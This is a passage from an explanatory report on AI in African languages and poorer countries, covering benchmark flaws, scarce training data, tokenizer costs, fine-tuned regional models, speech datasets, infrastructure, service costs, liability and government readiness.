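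The two best models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B, scored 60% and 59%. The researchers then collected nearly 195,000 dictionary entries and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn some of them into example lessons. After training on these lessons, Gemma scored 66% and Llama 70%. Models that other developers had adapted to African languages did surprisingly badly at first, averaging 32% to 41%. Belay and colleagues suggest this is because the lessons are in English.

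These scores may be a poor measure of how well the models know the languages. Before the extra training, Gemma's scores ranged only from 58% in Oromo to 63% in Swahili, a far narrower spread than in the IrokoBench tests. One explanation is that GPT-5.2 was mostly marking English explanations, since only one of the four criteria concerns accuracy. A confident, well-organised lesson that teaches the wrong word could still score fairly well. Native speakers checked a sample of the Gemini-written material, but the main scores come from GPT-5.2, whose command of Tigrinya or Lingala is uncertain. The study also included no learners, so it can't show whether anyone would learn more Hausa from the trained models.

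### Faults in the tests

Faulty test data can make a model look worse than it is. In IrokoBench's sentence test, which has three possible answers, GPT-4o scored 32.7% in Lingala, about the same as guessing. Yet it got 61% of the multiple-choice questions right in the same language. Every other model with published Lingala results on the sentence test also scored between 32% and 34%, including one whose training covered Lingala. The most plausible explanation is a fault in the Lingala data, such as answers attached to the wrong sentences. Leaving Lingala out would raise GPT-4o's average on that test from 64% to 66%.

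Translation is another source of error. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked mainly from French versions of the English questions, so errors could enter at either translation step. Adelani and colleagues also used software to check the translations, but it was unreliable for Lingala, Twi and Wolof because it had never been trained on them. So the checks were weakest for some of the languages with the lowest scores.

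Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation scores partly to known faults in FLORES, a collection of sentences that people translated into 200 languages. Other researchers built a reading test and a topic test from the same sentences, so three of the seven tasks in the readiness report rely on FLORES. The same faults can affect all three, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between tests built from separate sentences.

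Even careful translators can't always make two versions equivalent. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models react to assertive wording, had two sets of native speakers review its conversation templates in six languages. For Yoruba, the two sets agreed on whether to accept or revise a template in only two of six cases. That is a tiny sample, but a phrase that sounds firm in English may well sound rude or hesitant in Yoruba, and a model could then respond differently for reasons unrelated to its ability in the language.

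The wording of the instructions also affects scores. Adelani and colleagues tried five versions and published each model's best result, but ordinary users don't get to test five wordings and keep the best. GPT-4o's best average on the multiple-choice questions was 60%, and its average over all five versions was 55%.

Foreign test questions probably make models look better than they are. Adelani and colleagues chose subjects that they considered international, but American students had collected the original questions. A model can answer them well in Hausa by reading Hausa and remembering facts from mostly English sources, without knowing which maize varieties sell in Kano or what local people call a particular weed. Questions written by Hausa speakers would be a better test, although there would be no exact English equivalent to compare scores with.

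Most African languages have no such scores. The continent has over 2,000 languages, and FLORES covers 57. Azime and colleagues add Nigerian Pidgin and call 15 of the 58 languages "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The label means that a language is ready to be included in tests of AI safety, not that AI works well in it, and it depends partly on how many people speak the language and whether their governments have an AI policy. Wolof, Ewe and Luganda are among the 33 in a lower group called "emerging". Languages outside the 58, such as Tigré and Wolaytta, lack the standard tests needed to compare them with English, so a health ministry that wanted a chatbot in Wolaytta would first have to commission its own test.

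## Why does the language gap exist, and can it be closed?

AI works worse in most African languages mainly because developers have little text and speech to train it on. New training data helps a lot, but usually only in the languages it covers. General models may therefore close the gap on their own for languages with tens of millions of speakers, but somebody will have to pay to collect data for hundreds of smaller ones.

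### Too little to learn from

Companies train leading models on trillions of *tokens*, which are pieces of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines three collections of text for the 20 African languages that have the most, and reports 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana. Other languages have almost none. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) reports about 20,000 tokens of Fang, a language spoken in Gabon and neighbouring countries, which is roughly the length of a long magazine article.

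Much of the text that does exist is scripture. *AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) found that religious texts made up 73% of the sentences in one collection of labelled African text and 95% in another. A model can learn a lot of grammar from a Bible, but probably not the word for fertiliser. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), which gathered text in Ugandan languages, found that some Bible translations also use archaic language.

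Recorded speech is scarce too, and the amount depends more on who has collected it than on how many people speak the language. Wang and colleagues count 3,839 hours of Kinyarwanda but 1,115 of Swahili, which has far more speakers. They count one hour of Tigrinya. *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists a collection with less than six hours of Wolof. As with text, some of the recordings are mostly religious, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026).

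People also write the same language in different ways. Hausa has both a Latin and an Arabic alphabet, and Bambara has a Latin alphabet and N'Ko, a script made for West African languages. A model has to learn each version separately, from only part of an already small supply of text. Even experts who follow standard spelling disagree. *WAXAL*, a Google speech project (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), found that two people transcribing the same recording differed on 4.8% of characters. If those differences were spread at random, about one five-letter word in five would contain one (1 − 0.952⁵ ≈ 0.22). Software that exactly matched one expert's transcript could then seem to get about a fifth of the words wrong when scored against the other's.

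Companies have little commercial reason to close the language gap. Akera and colleagues point out that global developers choose languages by number of speakers, available data and potential revenue. These criteria mostly favour the same few languages. ChatGPT officially supported only 59 languages in 2025.

### Tokenizers built for other languages

A *tokenizer* is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build one by having software find the strings of characters that occur most often in a large sample of text, and giving each its own token. If the sample is mostly English, "water" becomes one token, while a Yoruba word may need three. The usual measure is *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word:

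fertility = tokens ÷ words

Suppose a farmer's question takes 12 tokens in English and 24 in her own language. AI companies charge by the token, so at $2.50 per million tokens, a million such questions would cost $30 in English and $60 in her language. A reply with twice as many tokens also costs twice as much, and takes about twice as long because the model writes one token at a time. A model can also work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 10,700 of these questions in English but only 5,300 in her language. A service in her language would therefore have to drop earlier messages sooner or give the model fewer pages of farming advice.

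Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured fertility for 11 tokenizers. The results for two of them were:

| Language | Tokens per word, GPT-5 | Compared with English, GPT-5 | Compared with English, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.73 |

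The alphabet matters most. Bambara is written in Latin letters and needs only about twice as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokenizer. Amharic has its own script, and Google's Gemma 4 handles it much better than GPT-5 does, probably because Gemma's tokenizer includes more Amharic characters.

In languages with long words, these ratios overstate the extra cost of saying the same thing, although Somide, who works for an African AI company, treats the two as equal. The Swahili word *nitakupigia* means "I will call you". If a tokenizer splits it into five tokens and uses one token for each English word, the Swahili fertility is five times the English. But English needs four words, so the Swahili message costs only 25% more. In languages with many short words, the ratios can understate the extra cost.

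The extra cost can still matter for a phone service. At the prices Somide uses, a 100-word question and a 100-word reply cost about 0.15 cents in English, 0.28 cents in Yoruba and 1.1 cents in Amharic. Fifty such exchanges a year would cost 8 cents per farmer in English and 56 cents in Amharic. By comparison, a service like Ama Krushi can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer in total. Using Gemma 4 instead would reduce the Amharic bill to about 2 cents. The model's lower price cuts the bill by a factor of nine, and its better tokenizer cuts it by a further factor of three.

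### Do extra tokens make models less accurate?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on IrokoBench's multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They could calculate fertility for ten of the models. For each of these and each of five subjects, they fitted a line across the languages:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × fertility

Here *b* is the change in accuracy associated with one more token per word. It was negative in all 50 cases and statistically significant in 24, of which 12 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12 cases, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, the line predicts a score of 58% at two tokens per word and 40% at three.

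The 50 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same languages, and a language that one tokenizer splits badly often fares badly with others. They also don't show that the extra tokens cause the mistakes. When a language has little training text, it gets few tokens of its own and the model learns little of it, so fertility and accuracy could be linked even if neither affected the other. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

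Their own results suggest that tokenizers are not the whole explanation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had the smallest gaps between English and the African languages, at 15 points for OpenAI's o1 and 23 for DeepSeek R1. The other nine models had gaps of 25 to 40 points. DeepSeek V3 uses the same tokenizer as R1 but had a gap of 34 points, so the tokenizer can't explain the 11-point difference between them.

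Somide compared GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages with their token counts and found no link (the correlation was 0.04). GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof, which needs only about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, and 59% in Amharic, which needs over seven times as many. Lundin's team also found little evidence of a link for GPT-4o in *The Token Tax*, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The link was significant in one subject out of five, and in none after the correction.

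A tokenizer can harm a model's performance in extreme cases. Computers store each Amharic character as three bytes, and the tokenizer in OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper can split those bytes across separate tokens. Diack and colleagues found that after extra training, 56% of Whisper's Amharic transcripts contained broken characters. Whisper's word error rate was 93%, compared with 41% for a Google model and 48% for a Meta model trained on the same recordings.

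To measure the effect in general, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. A 2024 study did this for European languages and, according to Lundin and colleagues, found that the choice of tokenizer could affect performance and raise training costs by 68%. Lundin and colleagues also argue that doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the cost of training, but that is a thought exercise and probably too pessimistic. Developers usually cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens should cost about twice as much.

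### Translating into English first

Translation avoids both problems if a good translator exists. In IrokoBench, translation helped a weak model but made GPT-4o worse. But translation software often leaves out the languages in which models are weakest. Meta's NLLB-200, the translator used in IrokoBench, covers only four of the 31 languages in which Akera and colleagues tested their models.

Translating may not save much money either. If a language model does the translating, it still has to read the question and write the reply in the farmer's language, which takes more tokens than English. Somide recommends translating only where no model is good enough in the language itself, and choosing a model with a better tokenizer where cost is the problem. That seems right, although a service that gives the model long farming guides can save tokens by keeping them in English.

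### Training open models further

Anyone can download an open model and continue its training with text in other languages. Jacaranda Health, which runs the PROMPTS messaging service in Kenya, did this with Meta's Llama to make UlizaLlama, a model for Swahili. The table shows what three larger projects achieved, with higher scores being better:

| Project and original model | Test | Before | After | Rival model |
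|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueLLM, Qwen 3 14B | Average of seven tests, up to 20 languages | 40 | 64 | 61 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Sunflower, Qwen 3 32B | Translation, 31 Ugandan languages | 19 | 40 | 35 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Sunflower, Qwen 3 32B | Knowledge questions, 3 languages | 28 | 42 | 65 (GPT-4o) |
| African Languages Lab, Llama 3.2 1B | Translation, 22 languages | 8 | 36 | 44 (Google Translate) |

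All three projects made large gains, partly because the original models were so weak. Llama 3.2 1B is tiny, and almost any relevant training would have improved it. The African Languages Lab's version still did worse than Google Translate in 16 of the 22 languages.

Local knowledge helped Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, build its Sunflower language models. Its developers scanned out-of-print books and transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a Kampala radio station, none of which a web search would have found. When someone asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport in Uganda, Sunflower explained how, while ChatGPT treated the question as one about distances in kilometres. Collecting the text was harder than training the larger model, whose main training run took eight hours on eight chips that would probably cost a few hundred dollars to rent.

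But a model that translates well may still answer questions poorly. Sunflower was the best translator in 24 of the 31 languages, yet it scored far below GPT-4o on knowledge questions. It also made up facts about things that don't exist, and sometimes answered in Acholi when people wrote in Dopadhola, a related language. A health service would need to check its answers carefully.

AfriqueLLM did better on knowledge because Yu and colleagues used a broader mix of text. In an experiment with a different model, African text alone improved translation but lowered the maths score slightly, from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding code, maths lessons and GPT-4.1's translations of English articles raised the maths score to 30.9. The best AfriqueLLM model still got about 52% of IrokoBench's multiple-choice questions right, while GPT-4o averaged about 66% in the same 11 languages, according to the scores Somide lists.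 The extra training also made the models somewhat worse in English and French.

The gains barely spread to other languages. When Yu and colleagues trained a small Qwen 3.5 model on their 20 languages, its average score in newly tested ones, such as Ewe and Wolof, stayed at 32. Adding text in 30 more languages, including these, raised it to 49, with no loss in the original 20. Evidently, a small amount of text in the right language helps more than a large amount in a neighbouring one.

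### Recording speech and sorting text

For WAXAL, African universities and companies recorded more than 14,100 hours of speech in 19 languages and transcribed about 2,340 of those hours. They asked people to describe pictures, which produces more natural speech than reading aloud. A smaller set of studio recordings for building artificial voices brings the total to 27 languages.

Training on these recordings reduced Whisper's average word error rate from 123% to 51%. (Added words can push the rate above 100%.) The rate fell from 98% to 43% for a Google model, and from 51% to 42% for Meta's MMS, which already covered most of the languages. Even the best model still got about two words in five wrong. Diack and colleagues also used Gemini to score how much of the meaning survived in the Google model's transcripts, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. Many of the errors must therefore be harmless,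 but losing a quarter of the meaning is still a serious problem when someone is asking about a sick child.

Other collections are growing too. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part of African Next Voices, another large effort to record speech. NaijaVoices has 1,800 hours of speech in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba.

Developers can also make better use of the text already online if they can tell which language it is in. Sorting software often mistakes a page's language for a better-known related one, such as Kirundi for Kinyarwanda, or discards the page. AfroScope, a newer program, can identify 640 African languages. On its own test it scored 98 out of 100, compared with 47 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model that Kwon and colleagues tried. On outside tests its advantage over earlier sorting software is much smaller, at 97 against 94 on web pages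 and 78 against 75 on human-rights documents. AfroScope will help developers find neglected text, but it can't help with languages that people rarely write.

### Will general models catch up anyway?

The best evidence that the gap will narrow is how quickly models have improved in African languages. Claude has made progress in Yoruba, and in the AfriqueLLM study, the small Qwen model's average score across 20 African languages rose from 31 to 46 between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. Special training had raised the older model's score to 55, so Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, achieved about 60% of that gain with a general upgrade. Tokenizers are improving too. Llama 3.1 needed about nine times as many tokens per word for Amharic and Tigrinya as for English, and Llama 4 needs about three times as many.

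Akera and colleagues argue that waiting for global companies would leave most languages behind, and that each region should build its own models. The results for Ewe and Wolof support the first claim, at least for small models, since training in 20 other African languages did not help with either. Larger models may transfer more between languages, but they can't learn vocabulary that exists only in a radio archive.

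The case for regional models is weaker. Sunflower and AfriqueLLM are both built on Qwen, so they depend on a global company for most of their ability, and a newer general model can overtake them within a year or two. The recordings, texts and tests behind them will remain useful for training and checking later models. Governments and donors would therefore probably do more good by funding data and tests than by funding a separate model for every region. A regional model is still worth having where a service needs one now, or where a ministry wants to run the software on its own computers.

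So far, much of the money has come from abroad. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and IDRC, a Canadian public agency, paid for Sunflower. Microsoft, a Canadian research council and the American funder Schmidt Sciences supported AfriqueLLM. Foreign funders can change their priorities, but the work has to continue after a grant ends because languages keep changing.

### Who owns the data, and who profits?

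Google's African partners kept full ownership of the WAXAL recordings, which gives them control over the original collection. But the project released the recordings under a licence that lets anyone use them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. A company could build a paid Luganda voice service from them without paying the owners.

Rewards for this work vary. Diack and colleagues say that the local experts who worked on WAXAL earned well above the average local hourly wage. For *WaxalNet* (2026), a later project that used the recordings, native speakers checked the software's transcripts without pay, though those who checked enough could become co-authors of the paper. Co-authorship is a fair reward for a student who wants a research career, but it is worth little to a farmer.

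The African Languages Lab is more restrictive. Researchers have to apply for access, some communities have agreements that prevent full public release, and contributors can withdraw their consent. Withdrawing has limited effect once a company has trained a model on someone's voice, because developers can't easily remove one person's contribution from it.

Restrictions also harm speakers. If a company can't use the only good recordings of a language, its products will probably work badly in that language for longer. A licence could be free for researchers and local firms but not for large companies, whose fees would return some of the profit to the people who supplied the data. This would work best for languages with many potential customers, such as Swahili and Hausa, because a company asked to pay for a language with 50,000 speakers might leave it out.

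## What else do AI services need in poorer countries?

AI services also need electricity, phones, a network, and somebody to pay the bills and take responsibility for mistakes after a pilot ends. Pilots often hide these needs because the organisers supply what is missing. In the Sierra Leone tutoring trial, for example, monitors charged the devices.

### Power, internet and phones

In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. An online tutor needs both, so at most 32% of these schools could have used one reliably. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that works through written messages would be little use to most of them.

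The World Bank's figures for households show similar gaps:

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | under half | nearly all |
| People using the internet, 2024 | about a quarter | 93% |
| Adults with a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | about 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone | about 60% of a month's income | about 4% |
| 5 GB of fixed broadband | 29% of a month's income | about 1% |

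Most people in poorer countries go online by phone, so mobile prices matter more than broadband prices. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that a 5 GB mobile package in low-income countries takes nearly half of what a household has left after buying food. It puts the price at more than 15% of the average person's budget and food at about 60%, so "nearly half" of the remaining 40% implies a price of about 18% or 19%. Because this is a share of one person's budget, a family that shares a package would give up much less of its joint income.

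Written advice needs only a tiny part of such a package. Even at 100 kilobytes per question and answer, a generous estimate for a few hundred words, 50 questions a year would use 5 megabytes, a thousandth of 5 GB. Data prices are therefore a serious obstacle to video lessons but a small one to text, if phone companies sell small bundles.

Skills may be harder to supply than data. Mahler and colleagues report that in 2023 less than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search. These countries also have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, but this matters less because a clinic in Malawi can use a data centre in Ireland.

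Reliability can matter as much as the quality of the AI. In Mali, improving the reliability of an app for community health workers more than doubled their chances of completing the expected number of home visits. Cheaper phones would help too. When Kenya removed its 16% sales tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled, though the tax cut probably didn't cause all of the increase, because phones were spreading quickly across Africa anyway.

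### Small AI

*Small AI* is the World Bank's name for tools designed to work where power, internet access and good devices are scarce. It comes in three forms:

| Form | Examples | What it runs on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | UlizaLlama, which answers mothers' questions in Swahili | A laptop, a good phone or the organisation's own server | Less capable, especially with open-ended questions |
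| Single-task model | Nuru, for diseased cassava leaves; Cough Against TB, which screens people by the sound of a cough | A phone, even offline | Can do only one thing |
| Large model reached by text or call | Rori, for maths; Ask Viamo Anything, for spoken questions | A data centre, which users reach by phone | Needs a signal, and the service pays for each use |

Whether a model fits on a phone depends mainly on its number of *parameters*, the internal values that store what it has learned:

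memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model needs 7.6 GB of memory. Developers can compress it to half a byte per parameter, or 1.9 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The compressed model fits on a good phone but would take up most of the memory of a very cheap one.

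A small model can beat a large one at a narrow task. For example, one trained to detect hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did better than a far bigger general model. But small models fail more often when conditions differ from those in their training data. An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photos because the lighting in their clinics was different. Smaller models also lag further behind in African languages.

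A village without a doctor needs a more reliable model than a hospital does, but it is more likely to have a poor connection. Where there is a phone signal, using a large online model is therefore probably best for medical questions. Offline models make more sense for tasks like checking a leaf for disease, where a wrong answer does less harm.

### What does a service cost to run?

The main costs of an advice service are its staff, the fee for each answer and, if people phone in, the calls:

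annual cost = staff + users × questions per user × (model fee + call charge)

Suppose 100,000 farmers each ask 50 questions a year. For each question, the service sends the model 3,000 tokens, mostly passages from farming guides, and gets 300 back. At $2.50 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, the model costs 1.05 cents per answer. Suppose also that a call lasts three minutes and costs 3 cents a minute, and that six staff cost $25,000 each. All these figures are illustrative.

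| | By text | By phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Model fees | $52,500 | $52,500 |
| Call charges | – | $450,000 |
| Total | $202,500 | $652,500 |
| Cost per farmer | $2.03 | $6.53 |
| Total if model fees triple | $307,500 | $757,500 |

Phone calls reach people who can't read, but here they more than triple the cost. The AI model accounts for only 8% of the cost of the phone service, so cheaper AI would hardly reduce the bill. Cheaper calls would reduce it far more, and a phone company might agree to lower its rates to gain customers.

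Even the text service looks expensive next to Ama Krushi, the Indian phone service, which costs as little as 15 cents a farmer. If the text service had a million users, the same staff and a model at a tenth of the price, it would cost about 20 cents a farmer. An AI service may therefore look like poor value in a pilot but be good value nationally. The reverse can happen if the pilot left out staff time or used free software.

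### Will AI stay cheap?

The World Bank warns that AI companies are charging below cost to win customers, so prices could rise. In the example, tripling the model fee would raise the cost of the text service by 52% and that of the phone service by 16%.

A large price increase seems unlikely for services that need only today's level of capability. The price of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later. Open models also limit what any company can charge, because a competitor can run the same model for less. The risk is greater for services that always need the newest model or that depend on free use. If a supplier provided the model free during the pilot, a ministry would have to pay $52,500 a year when the offer ended.

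Running an open model on its own server would protect a service from price rises, but only heavy use justifies the expense:

break-even number of questions = yearly cost of own server ÷ model fee per question

If a server and part of an engineer's time cost $60,000 a year, they cost the same as paying a supplier at about 5.7 million questions a year. The service in the example handles 5 million, so it would spend slightly less by continuing to pay a supplier.

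### Avoiding dependence on one supplier

The World Bank advises countries to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier. Free pilots, exclusive contracts and bundled features make it harder to leave. A ministry could protect itself by insisting on owning the conversation records, the local guides and a set of test questions. It could then test a competitor's model on those questions before deciding whether to switch. It needs the questions even if it stays, because suppliers update and retire models, and a new version may give worse advice in Hausa than the old one.

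The World Bank also recommends paying suppliers by results. This is difficult in health care, where a trial may need tens of thousands of patients to detect a modest benefit. A ministry could base part of the payment on results it can check every month, such as correct answers to questions the supplier hasn't seen. Paying per conversation would be a mistake, because it rewards the supplier for keeping people talking.

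Ministries also tend to buy AI with a project budget that ends at launch. The World Bank warns that they risk paying twice, once to build the system and again to repair it. A service needs a permanent team and a yearly budget, which a three-year grant doesn't provide.

### Who is responsible for wrong advice?

In many countries, it is unclear who is legally responsible when an AI service causes harm. Suppose a nurse follows a chatbot's advice and gives a child too much of a drug. The fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the developer of the app, the ministry that bought it or the nurse. Courts usually consider what a person intended and caused, which is hard to do when several parties are involved.

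Liability rules affect how people use the tool. If only the nurse is liable, she has good reason to ignore the AI, as clinical officers in Nairobi often did even when its advice was sound. But she has little reason to question the AI if following it always protects her. It would be better to make the clinic or ministry liable to the patient and let it recover any compensation it pays from the supplier under their contract. The software would have to record what it advised and which version of the model was running.

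None of this helps someone who uses an app at home. A patient in rural Malawi is unlikely to sue a company in California. The World Bank suggests starting with voluntary industry standards and existing consumer and data-protection laws, because new laws take time. But it concedes that many developing countries lack the resources to enforce the laws they have, and voluntary standards give an injured patient no right to compensation. This is another reason to be more cautious about apps that replace a health worker than about tools that assist one.

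### Keeping patients' information private

A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about HIV may share her question with a phone company, a messaging app, the health service and an AI company abroad. Relatives may read it too if the family shares a phone. Running the model on the health service's own server avoids sharing the question with the AI company and can keep records in the country, but storing them there isn't necessarily safer. In 2022, Ukraine moved more than 100 state registries to foreign cloud companies, and services kept running while the war destroyed buildings and equipment. A small ministry may also be worse than a large cloud company at keeping out hackers.

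Health workers can leak information even without an official AI project. In a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, almost half said they had put sensitive information from work into public AI tools. A nurse with no approved tool might well paste a patient's notes into a free chatbot. A ban would be hard to enforce, so giving her an approved tool that is just as easy to use would probably work better.

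### What do governments say is holding them back?

Few poorer governments provide such tools. None of the low-income governments that the World Bank surveyed for its 2026 report had organisation-wide licences for generative AI. Only 17% of low- and lower-middle-income governments had formal rules on how civil servants may use it, though another 48% were writing some.

Officials in poorer countries named skills and internet access as the main barriers to AI in services for the public. More than 75% also cited weak support for local languages. Inside ministries, the most common barrier across all country income groups was data quality and availability. Many records are still on paper or in systems that can't exchange information, so a better chatbot would not help a ministry find out which clinics have run out of antibiotics.

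The bank sent the survey to 129 economies, but only 60 answered any of it, and only 12 low-income countries answered the main questions. Governments with an active digital agency were probably more likely to reply. If so, the results understate the difficulties elsewhere.

Rwanda was still the only low-income country with a national AI strategy in mid-2026, while more than half of high-income countries had one. The World Bank's count leaves out Ethiopia, which has a strategy but had no World Bank income classification at the time. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, withdrew its draft policy in April 2026. Countries can run pilots without a strategy, as Ghana and Sierra Leone did with promising tutoring trials. A strategy matters more when several ministries have to agree on who buys, checks and pays for AI.

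### Who should pay for what?

The main proposals differ in cost and in who would bear it:

| Proposal | Who would mostly pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend electricity, internet access and basic schooling | Governments, lenders and phone companies | Takes many years |
| Cut taxes on phones | Governments, through lost revenue | The poorest still can't afford a smartphone |
| Provide free public AI tools in local languages | Governments and donors | Needs money every year |
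| Promise in advance to buy tools that work | Governments and donors, if a tool succeeds | Someone has to define and measure success |
| Share regional data centres | Groups of governments and investors | Doesn't help people without power or phones |
| Build a national model from scratch | Governments | Expensive, and soon out of date |

The case for electricity and schooling is strongest, because they are worth having even if AI disappoints. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps such as those in power and skills. AI can't build the missing power lines, and gaps like these are a large part of what has held poor countries back for so long, so this condition is a weakness in the bank's most ambitious promise.

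The case for building a national model is the weakest. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The World Bank argues that countries don't need to build all-purpose models, though they do need to adapt imported tools. Singapore, which is far richer than any country in Africa, planned to train models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, but switched to adapting open models when those improved.

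A promise to buy medical tools if they work is attractive because the buyer pays nothing for a failure. But a small local company may not survive until the payment arrives, so it would also need a grant or loan to develop the tool. Phone companies can profitably extend networks where enough people will pay for calls and data, but governments and donors would have to pay for networks in remote areas.

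Donors are well placed to pay for trials, language data and the first version of a tool, since many countries can share the results. They are less suited to covering annual running costs. Before a health ministry starts a three-year pilot, it should settle who will pay in the fourth year.
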